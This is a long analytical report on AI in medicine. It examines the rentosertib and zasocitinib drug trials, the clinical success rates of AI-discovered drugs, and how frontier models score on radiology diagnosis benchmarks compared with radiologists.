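Insilico Medicine's statements about how quickly rentosertib reached human trials do not all agree. Its filing, *Application Proof*, gives 18 months from the discovery of the target to the first human trial, and compares this with the consultancy Frost & Sullivan's average of 4.5 years. *AI Meets IPF* gives 30 months from the start of the project to clinical testing. The longer figure fits the other dates better, since Insilico identified the target, TNIK, at the end of 2019 and began its phase 1 trial in China in July 2022.

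### Lung capacity in the phase 2a trial

The first trial in patients ran at 22 centres in China from June 2023 to August 2024, and *Nature Medicine* published the results in June 2025. Researchers randomly assigned 71 people with IPF to one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. About half of the patients were also taking nintedanib or pirfenidone.

The trial's primary outcome was safety, and forced vital capacity (FVC), a measure of lung capacity, was a secondary outcome. FVC rose by an average of 98.4 mL in patients who took 60 mg once a day (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by 20.3 mL in the placebo group (−116.1 to 75.6).

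These intervals describe each group separately. To judge the drug, one has to look at the difference between the groups, which the filing gives after statistical adjustment. The confidence intervals in this table follow from its standard errors:

| | 30 mg once a day | 30 mg twice a day | 60 mg once a day | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients assigned | 18 | 18 | 18 | 17 |
| Average change in FVC | −27.0 mL | +19.7 mL | +98.4 mL | −20.3 mL |
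| Adjusted difference from placebo | −16.0 mL | +27.6 mL | +97.4 mL | |
| 95% confidence interval of the difference | −139 to 107 | −97 to 152 | −39 to 234 | |
| p-value | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.16 | |

None of the differences is statistically significant. Even for the best group, the data are compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or a slight harm.

Insilico stresses that the effect grew with the dose. But 30 mg twice a day and 60 mg once a day add up to the same daily amount, and patients on the first schedule did only slightly better than those on placebo. The gap between the two schedules might be due to the higher peak concentration in the blood from taking the whole dose at once, or to chance.

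The averages also seem to be based on fewer patients than the table suggests. A 95% confidence interval usually extends 1.96 × the standard deviation ÷ √n on either side of an average, where n is the number of patients. In the 60 mg group, the standard deviation was 141.1 mL and the published interval extends 87.5 mL each way, which gives 10 patients. The same calculation gives 14 for the placebo group. Apparently 8 of the 18 patients in the 60 mg group had no usable reading at 12 weeks, compared with 3 of the 17 on placebo.

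The researchers also ran an analysis that filled in the missing readings, assuming they were missing at random. If patients dropped out because the drug made them ill or their lungs were getting worse, that assumption is wrong and the drug looks better than it is.

In groups this small, one patient can change the result a lot. When Insilico first announced the results in 2024, BioSpace's *Insilico Aces Second Mid-Stage IPF Trial in a Row* gave the fall in the placebo group as 62.3 mL, not 20.3 mL. The company has also published an analysis that leaves out two patients, one of them on placebo, whose two readings before treatment differed by more than 600 mL. Leaving out the placebo patient may explain the discrepancy. If the placebo average came from 14 patients, removing one whose FVC had risen by about 530 mL would turn a fall of 20.3 mL into one of 62.3 mL.

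Other measures gave little support for a benefit. By the end of the trial, patients on 60 mg once a day walked 17 metres less in six minutes than at the start, and those on placebo walked 12 metres less. PUMCH reports a significant improvement in cough at the highest dose, but according to the filing, the average changes in the cough questionnaire's total score were relatively small in all groups.

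Blood tests were more encouraging. Levels of COL1A1, a protein involved in making the collagen that scars are mainly made of, fell most in the 60 mg once-daily group, and patients with larger falls tended to gain more lung capacity. This is the pattern one would expect if the drug reduces scarring, but the researchers measured many proteins, and some would show it by chance.

With this much variation between patients, a trial would need about 44 people with complete data in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 97 mL. Twelve weeks is also too short to show whether a gain in lung capacity lasts or whether patients live longer.

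### Side effects

The trial's main measure of safety was the share of patients with at least one adverse event, meaning any medical problem during treatment, whatever its cause. Insilico describes the rates as similar across the groups, and on this measure they were. The filing's more specific counts are less reassuring:

| | Rentosertib, all doses (54 patients) | Placebo (17 patients) |
|---|---|---|
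| Any adverse event | 43 (79.6%) | 12 (70.6%) |
| Adverse event attributed to the treatment | 34 (63.0%) | 5 (29.4%) |
| Serious adverse event | 13 (24.1%) | 3 (17.6%) |
| Serious adverse event attributed to the treatment | 5 (9.3%) | 0 |
| Stopped treatment because of an adverse event | 10 (18.5%) | 2 (11.8%) |
| Died | 1 | 0 |

The filing describes the death as unrelated to the drug. The most common problems were diarrhoea and abnormal liver function, which PUMCH says went away when patients stopped taking rentosertib. PUMCH also says the trial found no serious safety issues, which is hard to reconcile with five serious events attributed to the drug.

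If the drug works, these risks may be acceptable for a disease that kills most patients within a few years. But 54 patients are too few to reveal rare side effects. A side effect that affects one patient in 100 has a 58% chance of appearing in none of the 54.

### The phase 3 trial

Companies often run a larger phase 2b trial to confirm the dose before phase 3. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that Insilico decided to skip this step in China. A second phase 2a trial, in the United States, was still recruiting when the Chinese results came out.

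金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, describes the phase 3 trial, which will enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China and compare rentosertib with a placebo over 52 weeks. This time the primary outcome is the yearly rate of decline in lung capacity (FVC). The main secondary outcome is the time until the disease first gets measurably worse.

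*First Data on Efficacy and Safety of Nintedanib* (Wuyts, Kolb and colleagues, 2016) notes that nintedanib's phase 3 trials also measured the decline in FVC over 52 weeks. McTiernan compares the design to that of the trial behind nerandomilast's approval.

The larger trial will measure the drug's effect much more precisely. If it has 160 patients in each group, and their results vary as much as those of the earlier placebo group, the standard error of the difference will be about 20 mL instead of 70. The actual error will probably be somewhat larger, because changes in lung function vary more between patients over a year than over 12 weeks. Even so, the trial would be very likely to detect a true benefit of nearly 100 mL.

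Alex Zhavoronkov, Insilico's chief executive, hopes rentosertib will outperform the standard of care. A comparison with placebo cannot show this directly, so doctors might not know whether to prefer rentosertib to the drugs they already use.

### How much time AI saved

Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, reports the company's schedule for the rest of the project. The table combines it with the earlier dates and shows the number of months since December 2019. The date of the preclinical candidate is estimated from the reported 18 months.

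| Date | Step | Months since target |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2019 | Insilico identifies TNIK | 0 |
| Mid-2021 | Preclinical candidate | 18 |
| July 2022 | Phase 1 begins in China | 31 |
| June 2023 | Phase 2a begins in China | 42 |
| August 2024 | Phase 2a ends | 56 |
| September 2026 | First dose in phase 3 | 81 |
| November 2028 | Last patient joins phase 3 (planned) | 107 |
| December 2029 | First phase 3 results (planned) | 120 |
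| March 2030 | Application for approval (planned) | 123 |
| September 2030 | Approval, if the trial succeeds (planned) | 129 |

AI did most of its work in a stage that takes up 18 of the project's 129 months, or 14%. If that stage had taken the usual 2.5 to 4 years, the whole project would have taken 141 to 159 months, so AI saved an estimated 12 to 30 months, or 9–19% of that total. If the usual time is 4.5 years, as RTTNews reports, the saving rises to 36 months, or 22%. These estimates all rely on the company's own comparison with other drug developers, and no one can know how long this drug would have taken without AI.

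Software that designed the molecule instantly would have saved only another 18 months. Zhavoronkov told reporters that once a company has its candidate, "you're moving with the speed of traffic". In rentosertib's case, 25 months passed between the end of phase 2a and the first dose in phase 3. Recruiting patients for phase 3 should take another 26 months, at about one patient per centre every four months.

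AI's most important contribution may have been choosing the target, however, rather than saving time. If rentosertib works, and nobody else would have tried blocking TNIK in IPF, patients would not have had the treatment without AI. But the existing research on TNIK in cancer makes it plausible that another team would have tried it a few years later, in which case AI only made the drug available sooner. The phase 3 trial tests only whether the drug works, so its results can't show whether another team would have tried the same target.

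Insilico chose TNIK as the target in 2019 and had its candidate molecule by about 2021, before ChatGPT existed. It used software built for biology and chemistry, not frontier models. The company has since added assistants based on large language models to its platform, and a pause might slow improvements to those. A pause would not delay rentosertib, which now depends on a trial in which 320 patients take the drug or a placebo for a year.

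## Zasocitinib and the record of AI-discovered drugs

Zasocitinib, a daily pill for psoriasis, is closer to FDA approval than any other drug that people describe as AI-discovered. Its developers chose a target protein that geneticists had already linked to disease and used computers mainly to design the molecule, whereas AI software picked rentosertib's target. Most of the computing for zasocitinib simulated the physics of atoms, so people disagree about whether it counts as an AI drug.

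Two American companies, Schrödinger and Nimbus Therapeutics, developed zasocitinib together. Schrödinger sells software that simulates molecules, and its chief executive co-founded Nimbus in 2009 to find drugs with that software. According to *Selective TYK2 Inhibition*, an article in Schrödinger's own magazine, Extrapolations, the Japanese company Takeda agreed in December 2022 to buy the drug for $4 billion up front and up to $2 billion more later.

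### A known target with close relatives

In plaque psoriasis, an overactive immune system makes skin cells multiply too fast, which leaves thick, scaly patches. A protein called interleukin-23 (IL-23) is one of the signals that drive this process. TYK2, a kinase inside immune cells, passes the signal on, so a drug that blocks TYK2 should ease the disease.

Nimbus selected TYK2 in 2011. Genetic data linked it strongly to immune diseases, biologists had structures to work from, and the problem suited Schrödinger's software.

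The difficulty was to block TYK2 without blocking its three close relatives, JAK1, JAK2 and JAK3. Older drugs of this family block several of the four, and doctors associate them with heart problems and blood clots. These drugs bind to JH1, the part of the enzyme that catalyzes its reaction, where the pockets of all four proteins are almost identical.

### Calculating how tightly a molecule binds

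The team's main tool was free energy perturbation, which calculates how a small change to a molecule alters its binding to a protein. The software models the molecule in the protein's pocket, surrounded by water, and computes the forces between the atoms as they move. It then turns the molecule into a slightly different one in many small steps that could never happen in a laboratory, such as fading out a hydrogen atom while fading in a chlorine atom. From these steps, it calculates how much energy the change requires.

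The software does this once in the pocket and once in plain water. If the change costs less energy in the pocket, the new molecule binds more tightly than the old one. The formula is:

new dissociation constant ÷ old dissociation constant = e^((cost in pocket − cost in water) ÷ RT)

A lower dissociation constant means tighter binding. RT is a measure of heat energy, about 0.62 kilocalories per mole at body temperature. With invented numbers, one change to a molecule might give these results:

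| Where the change takes place | Energy cost (kilocalories per mole) | Difference from water | Effect on binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 3.0 | | |
| TYK2's pocket | 1.6 | −1.4 | About 10 times tighter |
| JAK1's pocket | 2.9 | −0.1 | About 1.2 times tighter |

This change would make the molecule about eight times more selective for TYK2 over JAK1. A chemist would know it was worth making before doing any laboratory work. But because the formula is exponential, an error of one kilocalorie makes the prediction wrong by a factor of five, so chemists still have to test the best candidates.

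This method differs from machine learning, in which a model such as AlphaFold learns patterns from thousands of known examples. The simulation needs a structure of the target and formulas for the forces between atoms, but no earlier data on similar drugs. Its drawback is that it takes a lot of computing.

### From thousands of ideas to one molecule

Schrödinger's *Design of a highly selective, allosteric, picomolar TYK2 inhibitor* reports that the team first aimed at the JH1 pocket. Its chemists drew up 4,000 promising molecules, and the software scored each for how well it would bind TYK2, spare the related proteins and dissolve in water. The chemists made only the 46 with the best scores, and nine of those met all the project's criteria in laboratory tests. The resulting candidate spared JAK2 well but JAK1 and JAK3 only moderately.

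Around that time, scientists at Bristol Myers Squibb showed that a drug could instead bind to JH2, a neighbouring part of TYK2 that regulates JH1. Drugs that bind there can be much more selective. Nimbus and Schrödinger dropped their nearly finished approach and started again with JH2.

They used faster, rougher software to screen 2.4 million commercially available compounds against known JH2 structures, which produced three families of hits. The team developed one family partly because it resembled a compound that Bristol Myers Squibb had published. Within three months, the team had several molecular frameworks with picomolar binding, which is about a thousand times tighter than nanomolar binding. It chose its final candidate within two years of the switch. In a test against 631 kinases, the candidate inhibited only one by more than half (54%).

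*Discovery of a Potent and Selective Tyrosine Kinase 2 Inhibitor* (Leit, Greenwood and colleagues, 2023) reports the molecule, and the Protein Data Bank lists three experimental structures accompanying the paper.

Extrapolations reports that the team simulated more than 13,000 compounds, and that testing them in the laboratory would have taken more than five years. The five-year figure overstates the time saved, because chemists without the software would not have made all 13,000. Schrödinger gives a more realistic comparison in a slide presentation, where it estimates that a conventional project makes about 5,000 molecules over four to six years, while a project using its software makes fewer than 1,000 over one and a half to three years. By the company's estimate, the software therefore saves between one and four and a half years.

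### Results in patients

Takeda ran two phase 3 trials, with 693 and 1,108 adults who had moderate to severe psoriasis. Researchers randomly assigned them to zasocitinib, a placebo or apremilast, an older pill that Amgen sells as Otezla. They measured the disease with the Psoriasis Area and Severity Index (PASI), which combines how much skin is affected with how red, thick and scaly it is. PASI 100 means completely clear skin, and PASI 90 means an improvement of at least 90%. Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026) gives these results after 16 weeks, with the two trials separated by a slash:

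| | Zasocitinib | Apremilast | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASI 100 | 33.4% / 25.2% | 2.9% / 4.3% | 0.7% / 1.1% |
| PASI 90 | 61.3% / 51.9% | 16.8% / 15.9% | 5% / 4% |

For every three or four people who took zasocitinib instead of a placebo, one more had completely clear skin. The drug also worked on hard-to-treat parts of the body. Chovatiya (2026), in *Q&A*, reports a clear or almost clear scalp in 77% and 74% of patients on the drug, compared with 7% and 13% on placebo.

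Side effects were also more common with zasocitinib. Atta (2026), in *Once-Daily Pill Zasocitinib Clears Psoriasis at Toughest Sites*, reports that 62.1% of patients on zasocitinib had at least one adverse event by week 16, compared with 50.5% on apremilast and 46.9% on placebo. Most events were minor, such as colds and acne, but 3% of patients on zasocitinib had a serious adverse event, compared with 1.5% on apremilast and under 1% on placebo.

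The evidence that zasocitinib clears skin is also firmer than the results available for rentosertib. The zasocitinib trials had roughly 10 and 16 times as many patients, and the differences are far too large to be due to chance.

### Zasocitinib and its rivals

A placebo and a weak older pill are easy to beat. The more demanding comparison is with Sotyktu (deucravacitinib), Bristol Myers Squibb's own TYK2 drug, which binds to the same part of the protein and reached patients in 2022. In a third phase 3 trial, LATITUDE Atlas, 606 adults took one drug or the other. Campbell (2026), in *EADV 2026*, reports the results at week 16:

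| | Zasocitinib | Sotyktu |
|---|---|---|
| PASI 100 | 36.5% | 13.9% |
| PASI 90 | 62.5% | 34.0% |
| Doctor's rating of completely clear | 43.2% | 18.5% |

The group sizes give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 16 to 29 percentage points for the difference in PASI 100 rates, so zasocitinib is clearly more effective at the doses tested.

Linda Stein Gold, who led the trial, attributes this to two properties of the molecule. In laboratory tests, zasocitinib is more than a million times more selective for TYK2 than for the JAK proteins, compared with about 87 times for Sotyktu. It also blocks IL-23 for 24 hours after a dose, compared with just under five hours for Sotyktu (Stein Gold, 2026, *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*). High selectivity may help indirectly, by letting patients take enough of the drug to block TYK2 almost completely without disturbing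 the related JAK proteins. In Dermatology Times' *AI-Driven Chemistry*, a Takeda executive estimates that, at the doses patients take, zasocitinib blocks 91% of TYK2's activity over a day and Sotyktu blocks 24%.

This trial is the best evidence that computer-aided design can produce a better drug, because both drugs act on the same target. But it compares only two molecules, and Nimbus switched to JH2 only after Bristol Myers Squibb had shown that drugs could work there. Another team with that knowledge might have improved on Sotyktu using ordinary methods.

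Other companies have reached similar results. The FDA has approved Icotyde, a pill from Johnson & Johnson and Protagonist that blocks the receptor for IL-23. Fierce Biotech reports that Icotyde's PASI 100 rates were up to 32% at week 16, and that it also beat Sotyktu in a phase 3 trial. Envudeucitinib, a TYK2 pill from Alumis, cleared the skin of more than 40% of patients by week 24. Comparisons between separate trials are unreliable, but if zasocitinib had never existed, many of its future patients would probably have had another pill that worked about as well. Zasocitinib is more convenient, since patients take it once a day with or without food, while envudeucitinib requires two doses a day and Icotyde must be taken on an empty stomach.

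The FDA gave Takeda's application a priority review in September 2026, and pharmaphorum expects the decision in mid-March 2027 (*FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1*, 2026). The European Medicines Agency is reviewing the drug too.

### Whether zasocitinib is an AI drug

Nimbus and Takeda, the two companies most closely involved with zasocitinib, describe the drug differently. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* reports that Peter Tummino, head of research at Nimbus, which identified the drug in 2020, rejects the label "first AI-approved drug". But Graham Heap, who leads the programme at Takeda, told Dermatology Times that AI let researchers design and screen many more compounds. Journalists often call it an AI drug without qualification. BioSpace, for example, described it as "designed with AI".

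The disagreement is partly about which methods Nimbus used. AIAIAI.FYI states that Nimbus combined physics-based simulation with machine learning to assess the 13,000 compounds. Schrödinger credits simulation in its account and does not mention machine learning. A team can combine the two by simulating a few hundred molecules, training a model on the results, and using the model to choose which of many thousands to simulate next. Tummino told Pharmaceutical Executive (2025) that Nimbus uses both, but was describing the company's general approach, not this drug.

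The rest of the disagreement is about what counts as an AI-discovered drug, and whether regulators have approved one can depend on the definition. The table applies three possible definitions to zasocitinib, rentosertib, the asthma antibody GB-0895 and the COVID-19 vaccine SKYCovione.

| Definition of "AI-discovered" | Products that qualify | Furthest stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| AI found the target and designed the molecule | Rentosertib | Phase 3 |
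| AI helped to design the molecule | Rentosertib, GB-0895, possibly zasocitinib | Phase 3, or FDA review if zasocitinib counts |
| Computer calculations of any kind guided the design | All four | Approved in South Korea in 2022 |

The loosest definition would also include many older drugs, since chemists have designed molecules on computers for decades. Under the narrower definitions, no AI-discovered drug has FDA approval as of December 2026. If the FDA approves zasocitinib in March, some people will call it the first approved AI-discovered drug, while others won't count it and will still be waiting for rentosertib.

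A definition should also apply equally to successes and failures. Anyone who counts zasocitinib as a success for AI has to count the failures of other drugs designed by physics-based simulation, or they will overstate AI's success rate.

### How often AI-discovered drugs succeed in trials

In 2024, Jayatunga and colleagues published a count of AI-discovered drugs in human trials, summarised in *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*. The researchers searched the pipelines of more than 100 biotechnology companies built around AI and found 75 compounds that had entered trials since 2015. By the end of 2023, 24 had completed phase 1, and 21 of those (87.5%) succeeded. Ten had phase 2 results, and four of those succeeded.

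The phase 1 rate for AI-discovered drugs is higher than the historical estimates of 40–65% cited in *Redefining drug discovery*. Its advantage over the FDA's figure for drugs that move on from phase 1, about 70%, is uncertain, because the AI rate is based on only 24 drugs and its 95% confidence interval runs from 68% to 97%.

The interval for phase 2 runs from 12% to 74%, so AI-discovered drugs could be doing much worse than the FDA's 33%, the same, or twice as well. One disputed drug can also change the estimate a lot, since adding a success would raise it to 45% (5 out of 11) and removing one would lower it to 33% (3 out of 9). If AI had raised the phase 2 success rate from 33% to 50%, researchers would need results from about 60 drugs to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

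Jayatunga and colleagues' definition of AI-discovered drugs included vaccines, drugs aimed at targets that AI had found, and existing drugs for which AI had suggested a new use. A repurposed drug has often already been tested for safety in humans, so its success in phase 1 is weak evidence that AI can design safe molecules.

Companies may also have picked easier problems. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an objection by Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. To separate the effect of AI from the effect of this choice, researchers would have to compare AI-discovered drugs with conventional drugs for similar targets.

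The evidence has hardly grown since. Reviews from September and October 2026 still rely on the same count, although its data end in 2023, when 67 of the 75 compounds were still in trials. Bilodeau likewise warned in a July 2026 overview, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, that the phase 1 advantage might not last into later trials. A 2025 review, *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*, is more sceptical, concluding that AI-discovered drugs progress through trials at about the same rate as conventional ones and that AI's main benefit may be faster work before trials begin.

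### Drugs that companies abandoned

Several well-known candidates have failed. The table combines cases from Bilodeau and three reviews: *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*; *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, which covers the methods and their clinical use; and *AI in Drug Discovery*, which focuses on failures.

| Candidate | Developer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
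| DSP-1181, for obsessive-compulsive disorder | Exscientia and Sumitomo | Dropped after phase 1 despite good safety results |
| VRG50635, for the nerve disease ALS | Verge Genomics | Failed to get past an early trial |
| REC-994 | Recursion | Showed limited benefit |
| A drug that blocks the A2A receptor | Exscientia | Stopped after a competitor's data suggested limited benefit |
| The company's lead drug | BenevolentAI | Failed, and the company cut 30% of its staff |

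In at least two of these five cases, the problem was that the drug, or others like it, did not seem to help patients enough. The cases do not give a failure rate, and most conventional drugs fail as well.

The A2A drug is the clearest example. Exscientia dropped its own molecule because of another company's results, which makes sense if the doubt was about the target. Even a perfectly designed molecule cannot help patients if blocking its target does not affect their disease.

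Researchers might count DSP-1181 as a success because its phase 1 trial produced good safety results, or as a failure because it never moved on to phase 2. Companies also drop drugs for commercial reasons, and according to the review that discusses DSP-1181, such decisions need not reflect a fault in the molecule.

### Why phase 2 matters most

The FDA's typical success rates are about 70% for phase 1, 33% for phase 2 and 25–30% for phase 3. Taking the middle of the last range, the share that gets through all three is:

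0.70 × 0.33 × 0.275 = 6.4%

Suppose that AI raises the phase 1 rate by 15 percentage points, to 85%, and changes nothing else. The share rises to 0.85 × 0.33 × 0.275, or 7.7%. The same gain of 15 points in phase 2, from 33% to 48%, would raise it to 9.2%. This table follows 1,000 drugs that enter human trials:

| | Enter phase 2 | Enter phase 3 | Get through phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical rates | 700 | 231 | 64 |
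| Phase 1 rate rises to 85% | 850 | 281 | 77 |
| Phase 1 rate rises to 100% | 1,000 | 330 | 91 |
| Phase 2 rate rises to 48% | 700 | 336 | 92 |

A 15-point gain in the phase 2 success rate would get slightly more drugs through all three phases than a perfect success rate in phase 1. Phase 2 starts from a lower rate, so a 15-point gain raises it by 45%, compared with 21% in phase 1. Other estimates of the phase 3 rate would change the last column but not the order of the rows.

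Improving phase 1 alone (second row) also requires companies to run 150 more phase 2 trials than usual to gain about 13 more drugs. In the last row, they gain about 29 more drugs with no extra phase 2 trials, but they need 105 more phase 3 trials, which are larger.

Phase 1 mainly tests whether a molecule behaves well in the body, while phase 2 is the first real test of whether acting on the target helps patients. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* therefore takes the high phase 1 success rate of AI-discovered drugs as a sign that AI is good at making such molecules, and their ordinary phase 2 rate as a sign that it is not yet better than people at choosing targets. Both conclusions are tentative because the numbers are small, but they fit the evidence from AlphaFold, which has had little measurable effect on the early search for drugs against proteins with newly solved structures.

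Some phase 2 failures come from the molecule, for instance when patients cannot tolerate a dose high enough to block the target, and better design can prevent these. Sotyktu's weaker results suggest that a molecule can limit a drug's benefit even when the target is right.

Zasocitinib's target, TYK2, was much less risky than those of most new drugs. Genetic evidence supported it, and the FDA approved Sotyktu, another TYK2 inhibitor, in the same year that Nimbus announced zasocitinib's phase 2 results. Zasocitinib's success is therefore good evidence that computers can help design molecules, but it provides almost no evidence about whether AI can find new targets.

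A pause on training frontier models would not stop Schrödinger's simulations or the specialised models that chemists use to design molecules. The larger potential loss is in phase 2, where more drugs might succeed if future models understood disease well enough to choose better targets. Raising the phase 2 success rate from 33% to 48% would produce about 45% more new drugs from the same number of candidates entering trials. No AI system has yet shown such a gain, and because phase 2 alone takes years, it would take a long time to confirm one even if a model chose much better targets today.

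## General-purpose models reading scans and searching for drugs

Transpara, AlphaFold and the software behind rentosertib are specialised models. The medical case against pausing frontier models is stronger if they can themselves diagnose disease or find drugs. Since 2025, researchers have compared frontier models with radiologists on difficult scans, and laboratories have tested some of the drugs and proteins the models proposed.

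### Radiology's Last Exam

Some patients and trainee radiologists already upload scans to chatbots. To test how reliable the answers are, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) collected 50 difficult cases for *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*: 24 CT scans (cross-sections of the body computed from many X-rays), 13 MRI scans and 13 ordinary X-rays. Each case had one correct diagnosis that a radiologist could make from the image alone.

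In August 2025 the researchers gave these cases to five frontier models, four qualified radiologists and four trainees. An exact diagnosis earned one point and a partly correct one half a point.

| Reader | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qualified radiologists | 83% |
| Trainee radiologists | 45% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 29% |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 23% |
| Grok-4 (xAI) | 12% |
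| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 1% |

Letting GPT-5 reason for longer barely helped, raising its score from 25% to 26% while the average time per case rose from 10 seconds to 66. The model's written reasoning suggests that more reasoning is of little use when it starts from a wrong description of the image. In one case, GPT-5 overlooked the ballooning end of a ureter, the tube that carries urine from the kidney to the bladder. It then described cysts in two normal kidneys and diagnosed an inherited kidney disease. The model also drew wrong conclusions from signs it had described. In another case, it listed signs of overinflated lungs but concluded that the X-ray was normal.

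Datta and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases, so the scores are weak evidence of performance on routine scans. Readers also had no clinical history, and access to that history improved radiologists' accuracy in the chest X-ray experiment.

### Rapid improvement since 2025

Three months later the same team tested Google's next model on the same cases. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model scored 51% through Google's website and averaged 57% over three runs through its programming interface. The model correctly diagnosed a case of appendicitis that GPT-5 had mistaken for a blockage in which one part of the bowel slides into another.

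The claim that it surpassed trainees is less secure. The original paper also gives the trainees' scores by type of scan: 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays. Weighted by the number of cases, these do not average to 45%:

(24 × 0.57 + 13 × 0.58 + 13 × 0.53) ÷ 50 = 56%

If 56% is the right figure, Gemini 3 Pro only matched the trainees. The same calculation does reproduce GPT-5's 30%, so the large improvement between the two models is not in doubt.

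A larger version of the test, RadLE 2.0, followed in 2026 with 200 cases and 16 models. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* explains that each reader also had to rate their confidence from 0 to 4 and could answer "I don't know". An answer given with high confidence earned full points if it was correct and lost the same number if it was wrong, while "I don't know" scored zero. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000 points, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

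Gemini 3 Pro gave the most correct diagnoses of any model, almost as many as the radiologists, but it did not lead on the main score because that score also penalises confident mistakes.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a fully confident answer gains or loses 10 points, and a model answers 200 cases with full confidence, getting 140 right and 60 wrong. It scores 1,400 − 600 = 800. If it had answered "I don't know" to 40 of the 60 it got wrong, it would have scored 1,200, more than the radiologists did. A model could therefore overtake them on this test just by recognising when it is likely to be wrong.

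Hospitals would need that ability before letting a model read some scans alone. It would also help when a radiologist makes the final decision, since even experienced readers often follow a model's wrong suggestions.

### Where the models go wrong

Several other tests from 2026 suggest that the main weakness of frontier models is finding the abnormality. *ABRA* (2026) tested ten general-purpose models as agents operating the software radiologists use to view scans. One task was to mark abnormal areas on the image. When the researchers told the models what the scan showed, nine of the ten scored at least 0.84 out of 1. When the models had to read the scan themselves, none scored more than 0.25, and four scored zero.

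A study of mammograms found a similar result. In *From Density to Biopsy Decisions and Malignancy Prediction*, Ardakani, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) gave the mammograms of 179 women to three radiologists and four models: ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Meta's Muse Spark. The models judged each image twice, once unmarked and once with the suspicious area outlined by hand. The radiologists saw only the unmarked images.

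| | Radiologists | Models without outlines | Models with outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions on whether to do a biopsy | 85–90% | 64–71% | 61–75% |
| AUC (how well a reader tells cancer from harmless findings) | 0.81–0.88 | 0.66–0.73 | 0.76–0.87 |

With the outlines, the two best models distinguished cancers from harmless findings about as well as the radiologists did. But someone had already done the hardest part of screening for them, and the shape of an outline may have been a clue. The outlines did not significantly improve the models' decisions about biopsies, and all three radiologists made those decisions better than every model.

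The models can also miss a second problem after finding the first. *ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) tested seven frontier systems on the cases of 32 real patients, each with a feature likely to mislead the models, and found that the models stop reading an image at the first finding. The test was small, and the company behind it invites AI developers to evaluate their models on its unpublished cases.

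A high test score does not always mean that a model has read the scan well. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) reports that such models can sometimes answer questions without the image. If a model can guess an answer from the wording of the question, its test score will overstate how well it reads scans.

### Comparison with specialised models

On narrow tasks, specialised models have done much better than general-purpose ones. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) compares GPT-5's results on collections of mammograms with those of specialised models. In one collection, GPT-5 was right about whether there was cancer 52.8% of the time, compared with 82.3% for the specialised model Mammo-CLIP. In another, it chose the correct category of suspicion 36.9% of the time, compared with 90.6% for a specialised model. The specialised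 models' results come from separate papers, so the images and conditions may not match exactly. GPT-5 is also an old model now. A fairer test would give the latest frontier model and a product such as Transpara the same screening mammograms.

Harrison.ai, which makes radiology software, tested its own model alongside frontier models. Axis Imaging News reports that Harrison.Rad 1.5, which drafts reports from scans and clinical information, was the only model to pass part of the exam that certifies British radiologists. That is the company's own result, and its *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that another of its tests, with only 69 usable cases, is too small for an unbiased comparison.

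Medical training does not guarantee a better model, however. In RadLE 2.0, models trained specifically for medical use did much worse than the best frontier models, attempting nearly every case and often giving wrong answers with confidence. The test covers many organs and unusual diseases, so broad knowledge probably helps more than it does in breast screening, where the software looks for one disease on one kind of image.

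Radiologists also do work that does not involve looking at images, and general-purpose models are well suited to some of it. *AI Spotters Catch Radiology Text Errors in Seconds* (Yesil, 2026) describes a study in which a general-purpose model found more errors in the text of radiology reports than radiologists did, and worked almost ten times faster. This could save time and prevent mistakes in treatment, though the text may show no sign that a scan was misread.

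### Drug ideas tested in cells

In drug research, a language model can search the scientific literature for untested links between drugs and diseases. Google's AI co-scientist, introduced in February 2025, is a group of cooperating agents built on the company's Gemini 2.0 model. Some propose hypotheses, and others criticise and rank them.

For acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, AI co-scientist suggested drugs that doctors already use for other diseases. Experts helped select candidates, and laboratory scientists tested them. Some inhibited leukaemia cells at concentrations that patients could tolerate. The system also proposed new drug targets for liver fibrosis (scarring). Drugs that act on those targets reduced signs of scarring in organoids, small pieces of human liver tissue grown in the laboratory.

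Robin, which the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse presented in May 2025, also analyses experimental results and uses them to suggest the next experiment. Its developers used it to look for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin proposed helping a layer of cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris, and listed drugs that might do this. People carried out the experiments. The best candidate, ripasudil, which doctors already use for glaucoma, increased this clearing in cells in a dish.

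Both systems address the problem of deciding what a drug should act on, which limited AlphaFold's effect on drug research. Existing drugs also have safety records, so researchers can often test them in patients sooner than new molecules. But the experiments on leukaemia, liver scarring and eye cells did not involve patients. Many drugs that kill cancer cells in a dish do not help people with cancer, and only a trial can show whether ripasudil preserves patients' sight.

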